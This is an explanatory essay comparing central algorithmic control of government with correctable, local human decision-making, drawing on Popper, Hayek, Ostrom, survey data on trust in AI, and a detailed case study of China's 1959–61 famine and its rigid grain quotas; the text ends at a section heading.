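# Should AI run society or only support local decisions? Central algorithmic control and correctable human government

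## What it means for AI to run society, and what makes a decision correctable

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to make or shape government decisions, such as which tax return an inspector opens, who receives a benefit, or where police patrol. The idea predates computers. Leibniz hoped that people would one day settle disputes by calculation, and Jeremy Bentham wanted lawmakers to work out policy as a sum of happiness. Public offices have used scoring formulas and risk models for decades, mostly under the modest name of decision support, as an essay from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World points out. More recently, a few governments and political parties have given AI systems a public role, and some governments have begun to introduce AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

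The political question is whether AI systems should make a society's decisions from the centre or help people and elected bodies make those decisions themselves, close to where the effects fall. One long-standing argument for local, elected decision-making is that mistakes should end sooner, because the people who suffer from a local mistake live near the people who made it and can vote them out. The argument doesn't assume that councillors and voters are wiser than planners or computers, and they may err more often.

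Central algorithmic control means that one automated rule or system decides for a whole country or sector, and its decisions take effect unless someone stops them. Decision support means that software informs, forecasts or summarises, and a named person or elected body decides. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, practises decision support. Citizens describe a problem to its chatbot, which drafts a proposal, and if enough citizens back the draft, the party's lawmakers may put it to the national legislature, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. Another Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, went further and announced that an AI would be its leader. It holds no seats in the national legislature, and it must still name a human representative for official filings, according to TRT World.

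The line between supporting a decision and making it is less clear in practice than in a definition. Software that ranks cases for an official also determines which cases she never reaches, and an official who approves several hundred recommendations a day is probably not weighing each one. If the software's outcome takes effect when nobody acts, the software is making the decision, even if the organisation chart assigns it to an official.

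### Three questions in one

"Should AI run society?" combines three questions: whether a machine or a person decides, whether the decision is central or local, and whether the governed can remove those in charge. The answers can occur in any combination.

| Who decides | Where | Can the governed remove those in charge? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Centrally | Yes | A finance minister in an elected government sets the income tax |
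| A person | Centrally | No | China's leaders set grain quotas during the famine of 1959–1961 |
| A person | Locally | Yes | An elected town council plans the bus routes |
| A person | Locally | No | A hereditary lord settles disputes on his estate |
| A machine | Centrally | Yes | Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts automatically under an elected government |
| A machine | Centrally | No | AI agents in the United Arab Emirates, if its unelected rulers let them grant or refuse permits alone |
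| A machine | Locally | Yes | Software times the traffic lights in a city with an elected mayor |
| A machine | Locally | No | Cameras issue fines by themselves in a town under an appointed governor |

China's famine happened without computers, and Robodebt happened under a government that faced elections. Rulers whom nobody can remove are therefore a separate danger from computers that plan or decide, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?* (Bailey, 2019) quotes a similar view from James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies: Orwellian uses of algorithms are an argument against authoritarian governments and weak democratic institutions, not against algorithms themselves.

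Who holds power, what software does for them and whether they can be removed are related questions. A ruler who needs thousands of clerks and police officers to carry out an order depends on their cooperation, and they can refuse, delay or leak it. A ruler whose software does the same work needs fewer of them. Even when a machine makes the decisions, somebody chose its objective, pays for it and can alter it, so we still have to ask whether those people can be removed.

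### Removing the rulers, and knowing what they do not know

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule, and Popper thought that any answer, whether the wise, the workers or the people, becomes a reason to give that group unchecked power. His own question leads to the removal test, which a government passes if the governed can dismiss it without bloodshed, for instance at a general election. Popper used "democracy" for a government that passes this test and "tyranny" for one that only a revolution can remove.

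The claim that AI would govern more wisely than people is an answer to Plato's question of who should rule, and it may be correct. The removal test depends instead on who can switch the system off, who can dismiss the officials who keep it on, and how difficult or risky it is for them to try. But the test covers only rulers, and a harmful rule can stay in force through several changes of government. To address that problem, Popper preferred small reforms, whose results people can check, to redesigning a whole society at once.

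In the same year the economist Friedrich Hayek published "The Use of Knowledge in Society", his case against central economic planning. It rests on dispersed knowledge: facts about local needs and conditions that no single office holds, some of which nobody can write down. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, breaks the argument into five conditions:

1. No single mind ever has all the data that a rational allocation of resources requires, because many people each hold a part.
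2. Much of it is knowledge of a particular time and place, bound up with practice and hard to state as a rule.
3. Circumstances keep changing, so a centre that did manage to collect everything might still react too late.
4. Prices condense news about scarcity and demand into a number on which people can act while knowing very little else.
5. Prices do this only where there is competition and property.

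Hayek used tin as an example. If a mine fails or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and users everywhere economise on it. Hardly any of them need to know which of the two happened.

Faster computers ease part of this by taking in more recorded data and reacting sooner, though whether that would be enough to plan an economy became a long debate. They help less with facts that nobody has recorded. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public views on AI, extends the point to the companies that build language models. In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) cites models that helped people get around India's laws against using ultrasound to select a child's sex as a sign that central control of AI misses what people know locally.

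Hayek's argument applies imperfectly to government because no price exists for a fair disability assessment or a humane eviction rule. Gogoll makes the same point about software firms, where ethically relevant knowledge is scattered among employees and nothing like the price system gathers it. Moving a decision to the town hall puts it nearer the facts, but without prices, officials still have to learn those facts through complaints, meetings, newspapers, lawsuits and votes.

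An election combines local information with central computation. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where information resides from where computation happens. In an election, voters across the electorate hold the preferences, and a single trusted commission collects and counts them. An election works as a means of correction because it gathers information that only the voters have, counts it in one place, and can remove the people in power. It therefore does part of what prices do in Hayek's account, and it also lets people remove their rulers, as Popper requires.

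Elections convey information more crudely than prices, which change every day and each concern one good. An election comes every few years and covers the government's whole record, so voters cannot mark on the ballot which rule did the harm. The voters a rule hurts may also be too few to change the result. For these reasons, countries that pass the removal test still rely on courts, auditors, ombudsmen and reporters between elections.

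### From a wrong decision to a repaired one

Suppose a ministry automates its winter heating grant and stops paying any household that uses almost no electricity, because it assumes the house is empty. In one hill district, most of these households are pensioners who burn wood because they cannot afford electricity, as the local postman could have told the ministry. Correcting a decision means noticing that it is wrong, stopping it and repairing the harm to those affected. In a case like this, correction takes five steps.

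Before a decision can be corrected, someone has to notice that it was made. The pensioner whose money has stopped may think the payment is late, and the programmer who knows how the meter rule works may see it only as a data-cleaning step. Gogoll gives a similar case, in which a developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it but thinks of this as an engineering trade-off, never as a privacy decision.

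Then someone has to report it to a person with power over the rule. A clerk may hear the same story thirty times and have nowhere on the form to record it. Colleagues also tend to trust a developer about code but discount what she says about its ethics, which is how Gogoll explains why warnings weaken as they pass between departments.

The person with power must decide that the rule is wrong. The obstacles to this are pride, cost and politics, which better data may not overcome.

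The next step is to stop the rule, which can be harder than it sounds. Gogoll cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a society cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then too much depends on it. TRT World observes that systems that update themselves add another difficulty, because a court or parliament has to establish which version it is reviewing.

Repair comes last: arrears, apologies, medical bills. Some harm nobody can repair.

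Correction time is the span from the first wrong decision until the rule that produced it stops. It covers the steps up to stopping and leaves out repair. With it, a very simple model is possible:

expected harm = chance of error × harm per year × correction time

In an invented example, a central rule has a 5% chance of being wrong and takes 4 years to correct, while local rules each have a 10% chance of being wrong and take 1 year. In both cases, an error covering the whole country would do 1 unit of harm per year. The expected harm is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 under the central rule and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 under local rules, so local rules do half the expected harm even though they are wrong twice as often. If the central rule took 2 years to correct, the expected harm would be equal, and if it took less, the central rule would do better. In general, the central rule does better when the ratio of its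 correction time to the local one is smaller than the ratio of the local error rate to its own.

The numbers let us state exactly what the two sides disagree about, though they prove nothing about any real government. A defender of central control can accept the whole model and argue that modern monitoring has brought the correction time below the threshold. That depends on which step was slow. Suppose the centre's 4 years consist of 1 year to notice and report the error and 3 years in which ministers deny it. Software that detects the error on the first day removes only the first year, so the product falls to 0.15 and the centre still does worse in the model.

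If an error begins at a random moment in a four-year term, voters see it at once, and only the next election can end it, the average wait for correction is 2 years. With the numbers above, that is the threshold at which a central government does as well as the towns. If nobody can dismiss the government, the wait has no such limit.

The model assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate, but harm often grows, as when debts gather interest or a hungry family sells its tools. If yearly harm rises in proportion to how long the error has lasted, total harm rises with the square of the correction time. The centre's disadvantage in the example is then eight to one instead of two to one, and it has to correct its errors within about 1.4 years to eliminate that disadvantage. The model also leaves out the cost of repair and treats a year of error as equally bad wherever it falls.

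### A hundred towns and one rule

Correlated error is the same mistake made everywhere at once because every place follows the same rule. If 100 towns of equal size each write their own rule, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 10 towns are wrong on average. At least one town is almost always wrong, but the chance that 20 or more are wrong at once is about 0.2%. If all 100 instead follow a single central rule with a 5% chance of error, the average drops to 5 towns, but there is a 5% chance that every town is wrong and a 95% chance that none is.

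The central rule produces less error on average until correction time is counted. An average of 5 towns in error for 4 years makes 20 town-years of error, against 10 under the local rules. Correlation also matters for two reasons that the averages don't show. First, if 10 towns fail, the other 90 can send food, money or doctors, but no town can help if all 100 fail together. Second, residents of a town with a bad rule can compare it with better rules in neighbouring towns, where they have cousins. A single rule removes that comparison, so people probably take longer to notice the error. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) proposes a general form of this idea, in which differences in how people see the world act as a distributed capacity to detect errors that no single point of view would catch. The proposal is theoretical, and no measurements support it yet.

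The most doubtful assumption is that towns make errors independently, because they copy each other, hire the same consultants and buy the same software. If the errors of any two towns have a correlation of only 0.2, the average stays at 10 wrong towns but the standard deviation rises from 3 to nearly 14, so the worst years are much worse. If a hundred councils each ask the same AI model for advice and mostly take it, they still make their own decisions in law but lose much of the protection that local decisions give against many towns being wrong at once.

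### What the centre does better

The example above flatters the towns, and a fair comparison needs the other side at full strength.

Local decisions can harm people outside the area. A town that lets its factory foul the river gains the jobs while the pollution flows downstream, so its own voters have no reason to correct the decision. Epidemics, power grids and carbon emissions raise the same problem. Local decisions can also lead to unequal treatment. Two families in identical circumstances should perhaps not get different benefits because they live in different municipalities, and only a common rule can guarantee that they get the same ones. Scale is a third problem for local control. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay that defends dispersed power, concedes that a federation of small community-run AI models would still need someone to pay for the computers,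 set technical standards and settle disputes over data. It also concedes that giving up large models could mean giving up public goods such as AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Central control can be faster than local government even at correcting errors, because one fix to a central rule does what would otherwise require 100 councils to correct the same error in their own rules. A central system can also detect rare harms that no single town could. If a rule injures one person in 10,000, a town of 10,000 has a single puzzling case, while the national file for 100 such towns has 100 cases with something in common.

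Some places never correct their own wrongs because those who hold local power benefit from them. Southern US states kept racial segregation in their laws for generations, until federal courts and Congress ended it. The worked example assumed that towns correct their errors in one year, and including places that never do so is enough to reverse its result. If nine in ten erring towns take a year to correct themselves and the tenth takes twenty, the average correction time becomes 2.9 years and the local product 0.29, worse than the centre's 0.20. The centre does better whenever the tenth town takes more than eleven years.

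An organised minority can also quietly take over a participatory process. The Cosmos Institute observes that participants in design sessions are usually activists, academics and participation professionals, and that the anarchist tradition behind many such schemes never developed a safeguard against an organised few. It also credits Alexis de Tocqueville with seeing that pressure to conform can make even a decentralised community unfree.

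### The case for letting a machine decide

The arguments so far would also apply to a central office staffed by people, but there are separate arguments for using a machine. A program has no relatives to favor when awarding contracts, and it treats the thousandth applicant of the day like the first. According to Bailey, John Danaher, a legal scholar who calls government by algorithm "algocracy", reports that some researchers think such systems could be faster, more efficient and less biased than traditional human decision-making. Hughes advocates automation more directly, arguing that bureaucracies are already algorithms written by technocrats and that "their automation simply removes bureaucrats and paper". Albania's government cited corruption as a reason for giving an AI system a role in public contracts. Others add that auditors can examine an algorithm more easily than an official's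 mind.

Hughes has a strong point where the law has already settled what should happen. Deciding whether an applicant's income falls below a statutory limit takes no wisdom, and a clerk who bends the answer for friends does harm. But even there, a consistent program repeats its mistake for everyone in the same situation. Bailey also reports the objections of Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist in Zurich, who holds that centralised systems are especially vulnerable to hacking, corruption and error. Helbing adds that steering people from the centre weakens families, churches and associations, leads people into the same bad choices, and reduces the diversity that a society draws on when something goes wrong. Bailey found this diagnosis persuasive, but was much less persuaded by Helbing's alternative, an open data network that billions of people would have to join voluntarily.

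The law does not settle most political decisions, and critics of algorithmic rule argue that a machine gains no right to make them by detecting more than people can. Danaher likens algocracy to epistocracy, the rule of those who know best. The philosopher David Estlund objected to epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008) on the grounds that being right does not make a person anyone's boss. Suppose a system correctly shows that closing a small hospital would save lives across a region but make births more dangerous in three villages. No official knew this, but someone must still decide how much risk the villages should bear for the rest of the region, and more data will not settle that. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Sorota argue in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country* that algorithms can optimise but cannot choose between competing values. They add that when an algorithm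 sets budgets or benefits without explanation or appeal, citizens have nobody to hold to account.

Defenders of this reply should admit that if the system is right about the hospital and the villages' representatives block the closure, people will die as a result. They must then argue either that people are entitled to make such choices even when they choose badly, or that over many decisions a correctable process does less harm than an unaccountable one that errs less often. Only the second claim can be tested against history.

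### More than one centre

Local capture looks like an argument for the centre, and it is an argument against leaving each place entirely alone. Polycentric government offers a third arrangement: several partly independent centres of decision with overlapping powers. The idea comes from Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, American political economists. Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures that users managed themselves, some of them for centuries, and won the Nobel prize in economics for that work. She found design principles that the durable arrangements tended to share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, lists eight of them:

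- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that fit local conditions
- a say for those affected in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that rise with the offence
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- outside recognition of the right to organise
- for larger systems, several nested levels

Nearly all of these shorten some part of the correction time. Farmers who watch the canal because they need its water notice a theft the same day, and a cheap local hearing makes the theft worth reporting. The nested levels address capture, because a farmer wronged by his own association can turn to people who are not his neighbours' friends. In eastern Spain, for example, irrigators' associations share out the water within each canal, and above them the Tribunal de las Aguas of Valencia has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral for at least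 five centuries to settle disputes between communities, as the Cosmos Institute recounts.

In the worked example, suppose such an appeal lets a regional court end the stubborn town's wrong after 3 years instead of 20. The average local correction time then falls from 2.9 years to 1.2, and the product falls from 0.29 to 0.12. Local rule again does better, because someone outside the town can overrule the town's decision.

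It is uncertain how far Ostrom's findings apply beyond water and fish, and she also found many failures among self-governed commons. Her successful cases involve people who use a resource and suffer if it fails, whereas most taxpayers will never claim the benefit whose rules they vote on. The Cosmos Institute would like professional bodies to govern the use of AI in their own fields, but these bodies may protect their members' jobs in the name of safety. Offices with overlapping powers can also blame one another, and they may act too slowly in an epidemic. Even the Cosmos Institute leaves some matters to states or agreements between them, namely protecting the most advanced models against theft and limiting their most dangerous capabilities.

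### What people say they want

Some evidence suggests that the public would willingly hand decisions over to AI. Most of it comes from Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's survey series, and commentators have often overstated it. The project recruits people through Prolific, an online panel, for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on a discussion platform, according to its *Global Dialogues*. The 2025 figures on trust come from three rounds, with 986 people in March, 1,058 in May and 1,032 in August. Across the three rounds, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and 50% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, according to the project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*.

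More than six in ten respondents did not agree that AI could decide better. Yet the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the "global public" as consistently reporting that it could, and Schmidt and Sorota repeated this in the *New York Times* as what people believed.

A larger figure, 58%, has circulated more widely. The Collective Intelligence Project's yearly report, *How the World Lives with AI*, gives it as the share of people who trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and press coverage such as CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) repeated it. An account of the May round in Tech and Social Cohesion's newsletter article *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* suggests that the figure came from two separate questions, in which 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their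 interests and 28% trusted elected officials. If that is the source, respondents were never asked to choose between chatbots and politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who agreed with a different statement, that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This is probably a slip, since the project's other publications put agreement with nearly the same statement at 37% or 38%.

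Agnew, the project's research director, also reports that 56.6% trusted AI chatbots, while 34.6% trusted AI companies. Letting a chatbot make a public decision gives the company behind it some control over that decision, and voters cannot remove the company.

The ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, included more useful questions. The share who thought AI could decide better than elected representatives was 36.6%, no real change from 2025 given a sampling error of about three points. But when the Collective Intelligence Project asked how people would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 8.4% chose a human who decides for them and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even on the assumption that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said that it should never set a criminal sentence,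 and 65.8% that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many respondents thus shared Estlund's position. Respondents were less strict about routine decisions, and 33.0% would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting in person.

The project acknowledges that these are not national opinion polls. Two thirds of the ninth-round sample were under 35, and participants were mostly urban and comfortable online, which may well raise the figures for trust in AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports similar views on delegation from separate surveys in Britain and Japan, where respondents accepted AI as a tool for members of parliament but strongly resisted letting it make the decisions. In the project's ninth round, 48.7% also said a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing.

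## China's famine of 1959–1961: a central plan that could not be revised

Between 1959 and 1961, China suffered the deadliest famine on record. The state took grain from the countryside under quotas that the central government set in advance, without computers, and that stayed in force unless it changed them. China had both a rigid plan and leaders whom nobody could remove, so we can't tell from the famine alone which did more damage.

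Most estimates of the famine's death toll are above 15 million, ranging from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. A few Chinese scholars argue that fewer than 5 million died, because they attribute much of the apparent loss of population to faulty household registers.

### How the state took the grain

From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer and seller of grain. By the late 1950s peasants farmed collectively, stored their grain in common and ate in communal kitchens, and the government barred them from moving to places with more food. After each autumn harvest, officials collected a quota from every district. The grain fed the cities, paid for imported machinery and went into reserves. The central government set a quota for each province, each province divided its quota among its prefectures, and so on down to the collective farm.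 A committee of about seven men made nearly all the decisions, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), a statistical study of the quota system.

Officials based the quotas on expected harvests. Under a 1955 policy, they estimated a normal yield for each piece of land and fixed it for three years, along with the amount the state would take. In 1958 they switched to forecasts of the coming harvest (Fan, Xiong and Zhou 2016, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*). Meng and colleagues think planners in practice relied on figures two or more years old, because checking a harvest often took over a year. On either account, a village's quota didn't depend on what it had harvested that autumn.

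The change of 1958 came at a bad time, just after Mao Zedong had begun the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Local officials competed to please him by reporting implausibly high yields. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed 2,015 jin of wheat per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September the record claim for rice had reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, while China's average rice yield today is around 7. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data overstated their 1958 harvest, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong.

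The leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating the harvest, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier responsible for agriculture, allowed for the exaggeration and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The corrected figure is 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and at his suggestion the country sowed grain on about 10% less land in 1959.

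Officials who told the truth took a serious risk. A purge of supposed rightists in 1957 had removed many able administrators and statisticians, and in 1958 the party ousted cautious provincial leaders such as Pan Fusheng of Henan. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had toured the countryside that spring, criticised the Leap in a letter to Mao during a party meeting at Lushan. Mao purged him. Sources differ on how clearly Peng had warned of famine. Meng and colleagues write that he feared one, while Fan and colleagues note that the letter attacked false reports of high yields but did not mention starvation. Either way, other officials learned that criticism was dangerous. When a few of them did report grain shortages in 1959, the centre told them to find their own solutions. Some months later they reported that they had, although the hunger had grown worse.

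The 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the one before, but the state took a larger share of it. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues study, that share rose from 19% in 1958 to 24% in 1959. Net grain exports reached a record 4.2 million tons in 1959 and were still 2.7 million in 1960. The grain exported in those two years would have fed some 36 million people for a year at about 1,900 calories a day, which is enough on average for a population doing heavy farm work. Fan and colleagues estimate 4.1 million excess deaths in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961.

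The government began to respond in the summer of 1960. It sent workers back from the cities to their villages, cut urban rations, and let families cook at home and grow sweet potatoes for themselves. Mao learned only on 24 October about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died by April. He then asked colleagues to gather information in different parts of the country and sent his bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw. In 1961 the state cut the quotas, began to import grain, and sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. The correction time, counted from the inflated plans of autumn 1958, was a little over two years, and more than half of the deaths came in 1960.

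### Why the richer region starved

An invented example shows how fixed quotas can starve people in a country that grows enough food. Two farming regions each need 100 units of grain. The expected harvest is 200 in the first and 120 in the second, so the state sets quotas of 100 and 20 to supply cities, exports and reserves. Then both harvests fall 15% short.

| | Richer region | Poorer region | Cities, exports and reserves |
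|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Planned quota | 100 | 20 | receive 120 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 | 0 |
| Grain left under the fixed quota | 70 | 82 | 120 |
| Grain left under an adjusted quota | 100 | 100 | 72 |

The richer region starves worse, although the two harvests come to 272 and the two regions need only 200. Since the quota equals the expected harvest minus the region's need, a simple formula gives what remains:

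grain left = need − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

Meng and colleagues call the difference in brackets the production gap. The same 15% fall creates a gap of 30 units in the richer region and 18 in the poorer one. False reports widen the gap. If officials in both regions exaggerate the expected harvest by 10%, to 220 and 132, the quotas rise to 120 and 32, and the richer region keeps 50 units while the poorer one keeps 70.

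A quota adjusted to the harvest would take 70 units from one region and 2 from the other, leaving each with 100. The cities, exporters and reserves would then get 72 units instead of 120. In 1959 China could have absorbed much of such a shortfall by cutting exports, but a poorer country with nothing to spare would have had to choose who went hungry.

Adjusting the quota to the reported harvest also gives villages a reason to under-report, because they keep any grain they hide. A fixed quota removes that incentive, and Meng and colleagues suggest that this was one of its attractions for the central government, which had long suspected peasants and local leaders of under-reporting. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010), an earlier version of their study, connects the planners' difficulty to Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge.

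A cruder solution is to take less every year. If the plan had always taken 70 and 2, both regions would have survived the bad harvest and eaten well in good years. China more or less did this after the famine. It kept the quota system but cut the state's share to about 10% of the harvest by 1965, and no later fall in output led to famine.

### Testing the quota explanation

In most famines people die where crops fail or land is poor, but the example implies that under fixed quotas more people should die where the land is good. To check this, Meng and colleagues first had to show that the countryside had enough food on average. They subtracted procurement from the 1959 harvest and found that 2,329 calories remained per rural person per day. They estimate that people need 804 calories to avoid death, and they admit the medical evidence for this figure is thin. But 2,329 is also above the 1,871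 calories they allow for heavy labour and healthy children, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the lower figure. If the average was sufficient and millions starved, some places must have had far less food than others.

Meng and colleagues next compared provinces. Because officials had falsified harvest figures during the Leap, they estimated each province's output from its temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to the harvest in other years. In ordinary years, deaths were unrelated to how much grain a province grew per person. In the famine years, a province that grew 10% more grain per person had about 1.4% more deaths the following year.

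Death records might be false too, so the researchers repeated the test using the 1990 census, which showed how many survivors from each birth year lived in 511 rural counties. A severe famine leaves few survivors from the birth years around it, because babies die and hungry women bear fewer children. Counties with better natural conditions for grain had fewer survivors born around the famine, even compared with other counties in the same province.

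Meng and colleagues tested whether the productive provinces had more fanatical leaders. They used five measures of zeal for the Leap, including the size of the 1957 purges and attendance at communal kitchens, and found that these provinces were if anything less zealous.

To estimate how many deaths the quotas account for, they reconstructed what planners would have expected each province to grow and compared that with its actual harvest. Mortality rose with the gap between the two. If every gap had been zero, as under a fully flexible quota, between 32% and 43% of the famine deaths would not have occurred. With official harvest figures instead, the main text gives 40–43% and the appendix 29–40%, so the estimate is probably accurate to within about ten percentage points at best. It also includes deaths that faster relief could have prevented, because the data do not distinguish grain wrongly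 taken from grain returned too late. The estimate excludes Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces, for lack of death records.

### Other explanations

More than half of the deaths therefore need another explanation, and there are several. China's government first blamed the weather. In 1962 Liu Shaoqi, then head of state, attributed the famine three parts to natural disaster and seven parts to human error, and Daniel Houser and colleagues later estimated almost the same division in a statistical study. Weather data for the period are contested, partly because a flood in one half of a province and a drought in the other can average out to a normal year.

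A second group of economists emphasises the collapse in output. An, Li and Yang, in *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, attribute over 80% of the fall in grain production to government policy, through excessive procurement and the transfer of labour and other resources from farming to industry. Hungry peasants then had less strength to work, which also reduced the next harvest. This is consistent with the quota explanation, since it explains how bad the harvest was, while the quotas explain who went hungry as a result.

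Others blame politics. The state protected city dwellers at the expense of peasants, and ambitious provincial leaders handed over too much grain to improve their chances of promotion. James Kung and Shuo Chen, whose work Meng and colleagues cite, attribute about 16% of the deaths to such radicalism among provincial leaders. Differences between provinces support this explanation. Anhui's leader, Zeng Xisheng, pushed the Leap hard and reported a deputy who raised the alarm, and his province had perhaps the highest death rate in China. The leaders of neighbouring Jiangxi delayed carrying out the Leap, which limited the damage.

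Fan and colleagues challenge Meng and colleagues most directly. They think the quotas were rigid only because the centre didn't know about the shortage. When floods ruined crops along the Yangtze in 1954, the state cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and also sent the province 0.45 million tons. In 1956, it again took less from flooded provinces. It stopped adjusting the quotas only in 1959 and 1960, when officials were hiding the shortage.

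Fan and colleagues support this by comparing central and provincial decisions about grain. The central government controlled how much grain left each province, while from 1958 provincial governments controlled how much went back to hungry villages. Provinces with worse famine returned more grain to their villages as early as 1959, but the central government did not reduce the amounts it took from those provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial leaders knew about the famine by 1959 and the central government did not.

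This reading assumes that the central leaders would have acted if they had known. Fan and colleagues argue that peasants were Mao's political base and that he had no interest in letting them die. But Mao had just purged his defence minister for criticism, and he may have preferred not to find out. It is hard to tell from the results whether the leaders did not know or refused to listen.

The two accounts overlap. Under a completely fixed quota, a harvest one kilogram below expectation would leave the region with one kilogram less food. Meng and colleagues find that the loss was about half a kilogram in ordinary years and 0.7 kilograms during the famine. The system therefore adjusted partly in ordinary years, and less when politics made honest reporting dangerous. The slow rule and the false reports probably made each other worse.

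The provincial grain relief complicates the case for local decisions. Local officials knew about the hunger and used their limited freedom to distribute some grain. But because they answered to Beijing and not to the peasants, they did it quietly and in amounts too small to stop the famine. Their secrecy also helped to keep the central government ignorant.

### Do elections and newspapers prevent famine?

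The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He gives two reasons. Rulers do not go hungry in a famine themselves, but having to face voters and critics gives them a strong motive to prevent one. Reporters and opposition politicians also tell a government what its own officials hide.

Sen mainly compares China with India. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people. Independent India has had severe crop failures but no famine on that scale, let alone the scale of China's in 1960. During the Maharashtra drought of the early 1970s, for instance, the state employed millions of people on public works so that they could buy food. Sen often cites Mao, who told a conference of seven thousand officials in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not understand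 what was happening below. Sen remarks that Mao saw that democracy informs leaders but overlooked that it also gives them a motive to prevent famine.

Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies. This figure does not settle the case against planning, because the planned economies they name, China, the Soviet Union and North Korea, also had rulers who faced no real elections. Famine also occurred in Bengal, which had private grain markets and no central plan, but whose people could not dismiss the government in London. Rulers who fail the removal test can therefore preside over a famine without planning the economy.

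Elections by themselves are too slow to stop a famine. Most of China's victims died within about a year and a half, and a country with four-year terms could easily go that long without a vote. Sen's argument works only if ministers act early because they expect bad headlines next week and angry voters later, so it depends heavily on the press.

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested Sen's mechanism within India in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002). Indian states share a constitution but differ in how many people read newspapers and how hard politicians must compete for office. Besley and Burgess measured how much public food and disaster relief 16 states provided from 1958 to 1992 when harvests fell or floods destroyed crops. States with more newspaper readers responded more strongly, as did states with greater electoral accountability. The study supports the mechanism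 better than any contrast between two enormous countries could. But it measures relief, not lives saved, and because every state held elections, it can't show what would have happened without them.

Critics have also proposed counterexamples. Bangladesh had an elected government in 1974, when a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people by most scholars' estimates. Sen's defenders reply that the government was already restricting its opponents and the press. It created a one-party state early the next year. Scholars still disagree about how many people died in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, and about whether the hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both under elected governments, counts as famine. If defenders can always answer that a country was not quite democratic or its hunger not quite a famine, Sen's claim cannot be refuted. All these cases are consistent with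 a weaker claim, that a famine that kills tens of millions is very unlikely where voters can dismiss the government and newspapers can report deaths.

A country can also avoid another famine without elections. China has had no famine since 1961, though it has had neither competitive national elections nor a free press. Its leaders learned from the catastrophe and took less grain, but only after the victims had died.

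Sen qualified the case for India. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), which he wrote with Jean Drèze, points out that India's ordinary death rate in the mid-1980s was about 12 per 1,000 people, against 7 in China. In a population of some 780 million, that meant 3.9 million more deaths a year. About every eight years, India lost as many people to its higher normal mortality as China had lost in the famine, assuming the famine killed around 30 million. Indian newspapers reported starvation but paid little attention to children who were underweight year after year, and politicians could tolerate this. The Chinese party that had caused the famine, meanwhile, brought basic health care to the villages. Elections and newspapers seem to correct sudden, visible harm much better than slow, familiar harm.

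How much it matters who rules also depends on the institutions around the ruler. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths is roughly random, so a change in economic growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found clear changes in growth, some up and some down, after the deaths of autocrats, especially those with few checks on their power, but no clear changes after the deaths of democratic leaders. An autocracy may get a better leader than an elected government would provide, but if it gets a worse one, the whole country suffers from that person's mistakes. The study measured growth, not famine, and finding no clear effect in a small group of democracies is weak evidence that their leaders don't matter. Still, the pattern fits 1959, when one man's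 refusal to believe Peng kept a policy in force for more than a year.

### Would computers have helped?

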